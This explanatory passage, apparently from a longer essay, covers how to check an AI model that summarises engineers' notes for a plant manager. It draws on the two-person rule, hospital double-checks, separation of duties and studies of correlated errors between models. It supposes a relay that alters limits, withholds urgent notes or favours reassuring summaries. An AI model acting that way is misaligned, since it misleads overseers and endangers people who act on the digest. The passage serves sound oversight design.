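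A reader who sees only the relayed text can judge whether it is plausible, but needs the original to judge whether it is faithful to what the author wrote. Plausibility is still worth checking, because an editor who knows the pump would stop a line that allowed eighty bar. A deceptive relay, however, will choose a change that sounds plausible, as Clinesmith's four words did to the supervisor.

An editor without the original can also damage a faithful digest. If an engineer reports something surprising but true, the editor may take it for a mistake and "correct" it. A more trustworthy editor would do the same, because it would still lack the information needed to tell that the report was true.

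Models that review text have both difficulties. For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in thirty pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had several models look for them. GPT-5.4, the strongest reviewer, found 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the omissions, although it could compare the text with the original request. The reviewers from other developers also flagged things that were not wrong. In 136 cases they reported that a tool or feature did not exist, apparently because they lacked information that the model that wrote the text had.

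### The two-person rule

The two-person rule is stricter than editorial review. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) uses it to stop one person acting alone from doing anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* defines it as ensuring that nobody has unrestricted access alone. Under the Air Force's version, staff must report a violation as soon as one person has had a chance to tamper, even if nothing happened.

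The second person must be able to check the first. Both members of an Air Force team, for example, must know the safety requirements of the task and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. A second reader who has the digest but not the engineers' notes would not meet that standard.

Sabotage of nuclear weapons is too rare to show how well the rule works, but hospitals offer some evidence. Many require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it, with mixed results. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to double-checking. It also cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two checks lead to fewer errors than one. A hospital audit, *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, found that errors were less likely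 to be harmful when staff had double-checked, though an audit cannot show that the second check was the reason.

The results may be mixed partly because the second check is seldom independent. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, observers found that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse had already seen or heard what the first one concluded. These "primed" checks did not significantly reduce errors.

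*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* reports how nurses on children's wards explained this. They said they lacked the staff and time for separate checks, and some thought many medicines were too familiar to need one. One asked why a dose that was right on Wednesday needed the whole process again. People who check the same model's digests every day will probably come to feel the same way.

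The recommended remedy is for the second nurse to work out the dose from the original order before looking at what the first nurse prepared. Likewise, a second reader at the plant could read the engineer's note and write down what the manager needs to know before opening the digest. Someone who reads the digest first will tend to look in the note for confirmation of it.

The hospital studies are about honest mistakes. The rule also helps against deliberate tampering, because a dishonest person needs either an accomplice or an inattentive partner. But the checker may be the dishonest one. Bunn and Sagan cite a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

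A second reader who can rewrite a digest is one more relay who could alter it, so it is safer if that reader can only approve the digest or send it back. This is slower than trusted editing, in which the second reader fixes the text directly.

### Asking the same relay again

A detective who asks a witness to go over an evening again is looking for contradictions. If the witness first says the car was outside the bank at nine and later says eleven, at least one of the times is wrong. If the witness says nine both times, the detective has learned only that the account is stable, because a liar can repeat a prepared story perfectly. An honest witness may also remember something new the second time.

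Asking a model for a second digest has the same strengths and limits. It is good at exposing random slips but poor at exposing settled habits, whether or not those habits involve an intention to deceive. If the model drops the pressure limit at random from one draft in ten, a second draft will include a limit missing from the first nine times out of ten, and the difference gives the manager a reason to open the note. But if the model drops limits because its training rewarded reassuring summaries, it will probably drop this one again, and the two drafts will match.

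The same model reading the same note will tend to make the same choices, so it can give a consistent account in a fresh session even though, unlike a witness, it can't remember its first answer.

Some evidence of this comes from repeated reviews, though not from repeated digests. Song found that when the same model reviewed a text twice in separate sessions, it caught about half of the planted errors both times, counting only those it caught at least once. A second review in the same conversation scored significantly lower than a single fresh review on a measure that combines finding errors with avoiding false alarms. Song's earlier work suggested that the model had become more confident in its existing mistakes.

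In the FBI case, the two answers that the supervisor received about Carter Page matched because both came from Clinesmith.

### Separate duties and separate routes

Separation of duties prevents one person from controlling every step of a sensitive task. In a company, for example, whoever orders goods should not also approve the payment, because that person could order from a fictitious supplier and hide the fraud. The U.S. Air Force applies the same principle to the seals that show whether someone has opened a component. The people who install the seals cannot also be the ones who store and account for them, since someone who did both could break a seal and quietly replace it.

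At the pump plant, the digest model should not keep the only copy of the engineers' notes, choose which digests get checked, or write the report on how accurate its digests were. Dividing these jobs makes an alteration harder to conceal, though it doesn't prevent one.

A checker can then go back to the source by opening the saved note or calling the engineer. This is the most direct of the five practices, and it is how the Inspector General's investigators found Clinesmith's four words. It can still fail if the checker misunderstands the note, or if the "original" came through the relay. A signature can rule out a changed original, and calling a number that the relay did not supply is often enough.

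A second account is weaker evidence than the original. Suppose the manager asks the shift supervisor whether the pump is safe, and the supervisor agrees that it can run until Friday. If the supervisor learned this from the same digest as the manager, the manager has only heard one account twice. A checker has to ask how the author of a second account came to know before counting it as support.

People who know independently what a message should say can help check it. In the hospital audit, patients and their families helped detect about one in ten medication errors. Some of them knew what the patient normally took. The engineers at the plant are in a similar position because they know what they wrote.

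### What two checkers miss together

A second checker is most valuable when it fails on different messages from the first. Suppose that relays alter 1,000 messages, and that two checkers each miss 10% of alterations. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If two checkers each miss 10% of 1,000 alterations, the first misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all the alterations go undetected. If the second instead misses half of the 100, 50 go undetected, or 5%.

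The second checker can have the same overall miss rate in both cases. In the 5% case it also misses 50 of the 900 alterations that the first checker caught, for a total of 100. An organisation that tested the checkers separately would find that each misses 10%, and might wrongly expect only 1% of alterations to get past both. It can find the true figure by giving both checkers the same altered messages and counting the ones that neither catches.

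The second checker is still worth having because it halves the number of undetected alterations. The danger is that the organisation relies on it as if it had cut that number by 90%.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, examined the same mistake in nuclear security. After the attacks of September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could make a site less secure. One reason is the common-mode error, an engineering term for "a fault that causes all the components to fail".

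In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan explains Sagan's point with aircraft engines. A plane with more engines is less likely to lose all its power, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and bring the plane down. Similarly, each new guard adds protection but is also another person who might be working for the attackers.

Even good checkers will approve a false digest if they both compare it with the same corrupted copy of the notes. A single dishonest checker can alter a message if every checker is allowed to rewrite it, but if every checker has to approve the message, one honest checker can still stop a false one.

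In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) pointed out that extra staff can also reduce the insider threat. A small guard force may not have enough people for a two-person rule, and one traitor matters much less among twenty guards than among five. This assumes that the other nineteen aren't also traitors, so twenty copies of one misaligned model would not offer the same protection.

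### Checkers from different vendors

Martin and Mercer recommend using language models from different vendors to check each other's outputs, much as colleagues may notice when one of them is behaving oddly. They give this as one example of how to keep models from straying from their goals, but they do not test it. How well it works depends on how often models from different vendors make the same mistakes.

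Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had guessed at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

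A different vendor's model can still be the better checker. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge solutions in subjects ranging from mathematics to general knowledge. Results improved more when a model from another family checked the solutions than when the same model or another from its family did. Models that were good at solving the problems were also more inclined to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. The benefit of a second model shrank as the two models' answers became more alike.

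Studies from 2026 give more reason for caution. The errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77 in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. (A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors give no hint of another's, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. In the example where two checkers jointly miss 5%, the correlation is about 0.44.)

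In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Together, the nine provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the nine were unanimous, they matched the human majority only 91% of the time. Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

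The models in those two studies are fairly old, but newer ones have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Among the leading models tested, errors were about as correlated in pairs from different companies (0.42) as in pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

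This seems to conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that using a model from a different family helps, but the tasks differ. Lu and colleagues included models grading their own answers, which the models tended to favour. Hossain and colleagues measured how often judges made the same mistake about a third party's text. An outside model may be useful mainly because it isn't marking its own work. That would be a good reason to have another vendor's model check the digest, but not to treat two outside checkers as independent of each other.

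If two checkers each missed 10% of alterations and their errors were correlated at 0.56, both would miss about 6% of alterations, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. At that correlation, both checkers would miss about 1.6%. But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so one of them would miss far more than 10% and raise many false alarms.

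Song's experiment with planted errors comes closer to checking a document. One review by the model that had written the texts and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by the first model found 64. If the two models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96. Two details weaken the case for mixing models. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer. The first model also wrote many of its reviews in English, and the scoring software searched for Korean keywords, so it may have undercounted the errors those reviews found.

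None of these studies tested models on comparing a digest with the original notes. That task may produce fewer shared errors, because the notes contain the answer. The studies also measured mistakes, not unintended goals. Models from two vendors could make many of the same mistakes without sharing the goal of getting the manager to keep the pump running. Martin and Mercer's proposal might therefore work better against a single misaligned model than against ordinary errors, but nobody has measured how often models from different vendors develop the same unintended goal.

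### Diluted responsibility

Sagan's second concern was that people make less effort when they expect someone else to do the job. Psychologists have documented this in bystanders, who are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Ghaffarzadegan adds that people who are unsure whether something is wrong look at how others react, so each member of a group can stay calm because the others seem calm.

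As Bunn describes it, Sagan's illustration starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the same numbers applied to readers who look for alterations and make independent errors, one reader would catch 75% of alterations, and two readers at 60% each would together catch 84%. Five readers at 15% each would catch only 56%, fewer than one reader alone, and six would catch none.

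Bunn objected that nobody had public data on how strong this effect was, and that a small change in the assumption reverses the conclusion. If each extra guard makes the others only 5% less effective than they were, the group's effectiveness climbs to nearly 100%. In Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation, reduced effort made extra guards less useful, but adding guards lowered security only when attackers infiltrated the force.

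When a second model checks the first model's work, the people around them may make less effort, though the first model won't necessarily do so. If the digest is marked as approved by a second model, the manager will probably open fewer notes. The plant is then safer only if the second model catches more than the manager used to. It helps to give each checker a definite job, such as comparing every pressure limit with the notes, and to record who did it, so that nobody can assume someone else has checked the limits.

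### Cost, delay and useful editing

Checking a digest against the original notes uses up some of the time the digest saves. If a person needs a minute to compare each of forty notes with its line in the digest, the check takes forty minutes, and the manager might have read the notes in about that time. The check is more worthwhile if fifty managers read the same digest, because it only has to be done once. Using a second model for the check takes much less staff time, but it misses any errors the two models share.

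Checks also cause delay, and a warning that a pump is about to fail should not wait for a second reader. The Air Force allows exceptions to its two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or a weapon's security. The plant could send urgent notes straight to the manager in the engineer's own words, which is faster than checking and leaves the relay nothing to alter. But if the digest model decides which notes are urgent, it can hold back the most important ones.

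The least visible drawback is the loss of useful editing. A checker who objects to every difference between a digest and its notes will push the model towards copying out the notes in full, and the manager will again have to read all forty. A cautious editor who restores every caveat can bury the important ones. An editor who is more trusted but less capable may replace a clear, faithful sentence with a muddled one. Revision also carries a risk, because even strong models introduce errors when they edit a document repeatedly.

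The plant can keep most of the benefit of the digest by checking some parts of it more closely than others. A second reader could compare every pressure limit, date and instruction with the engineer's note, because somebody may act on those directly. For the rest, a quick read for sense and an occasional comparison with the notes may be enough. The digest model could still turn a rambling paragraph about a noisy bearing into one clear line, and the second reader would check only whether the engineer had asked anyone to stop the pump.
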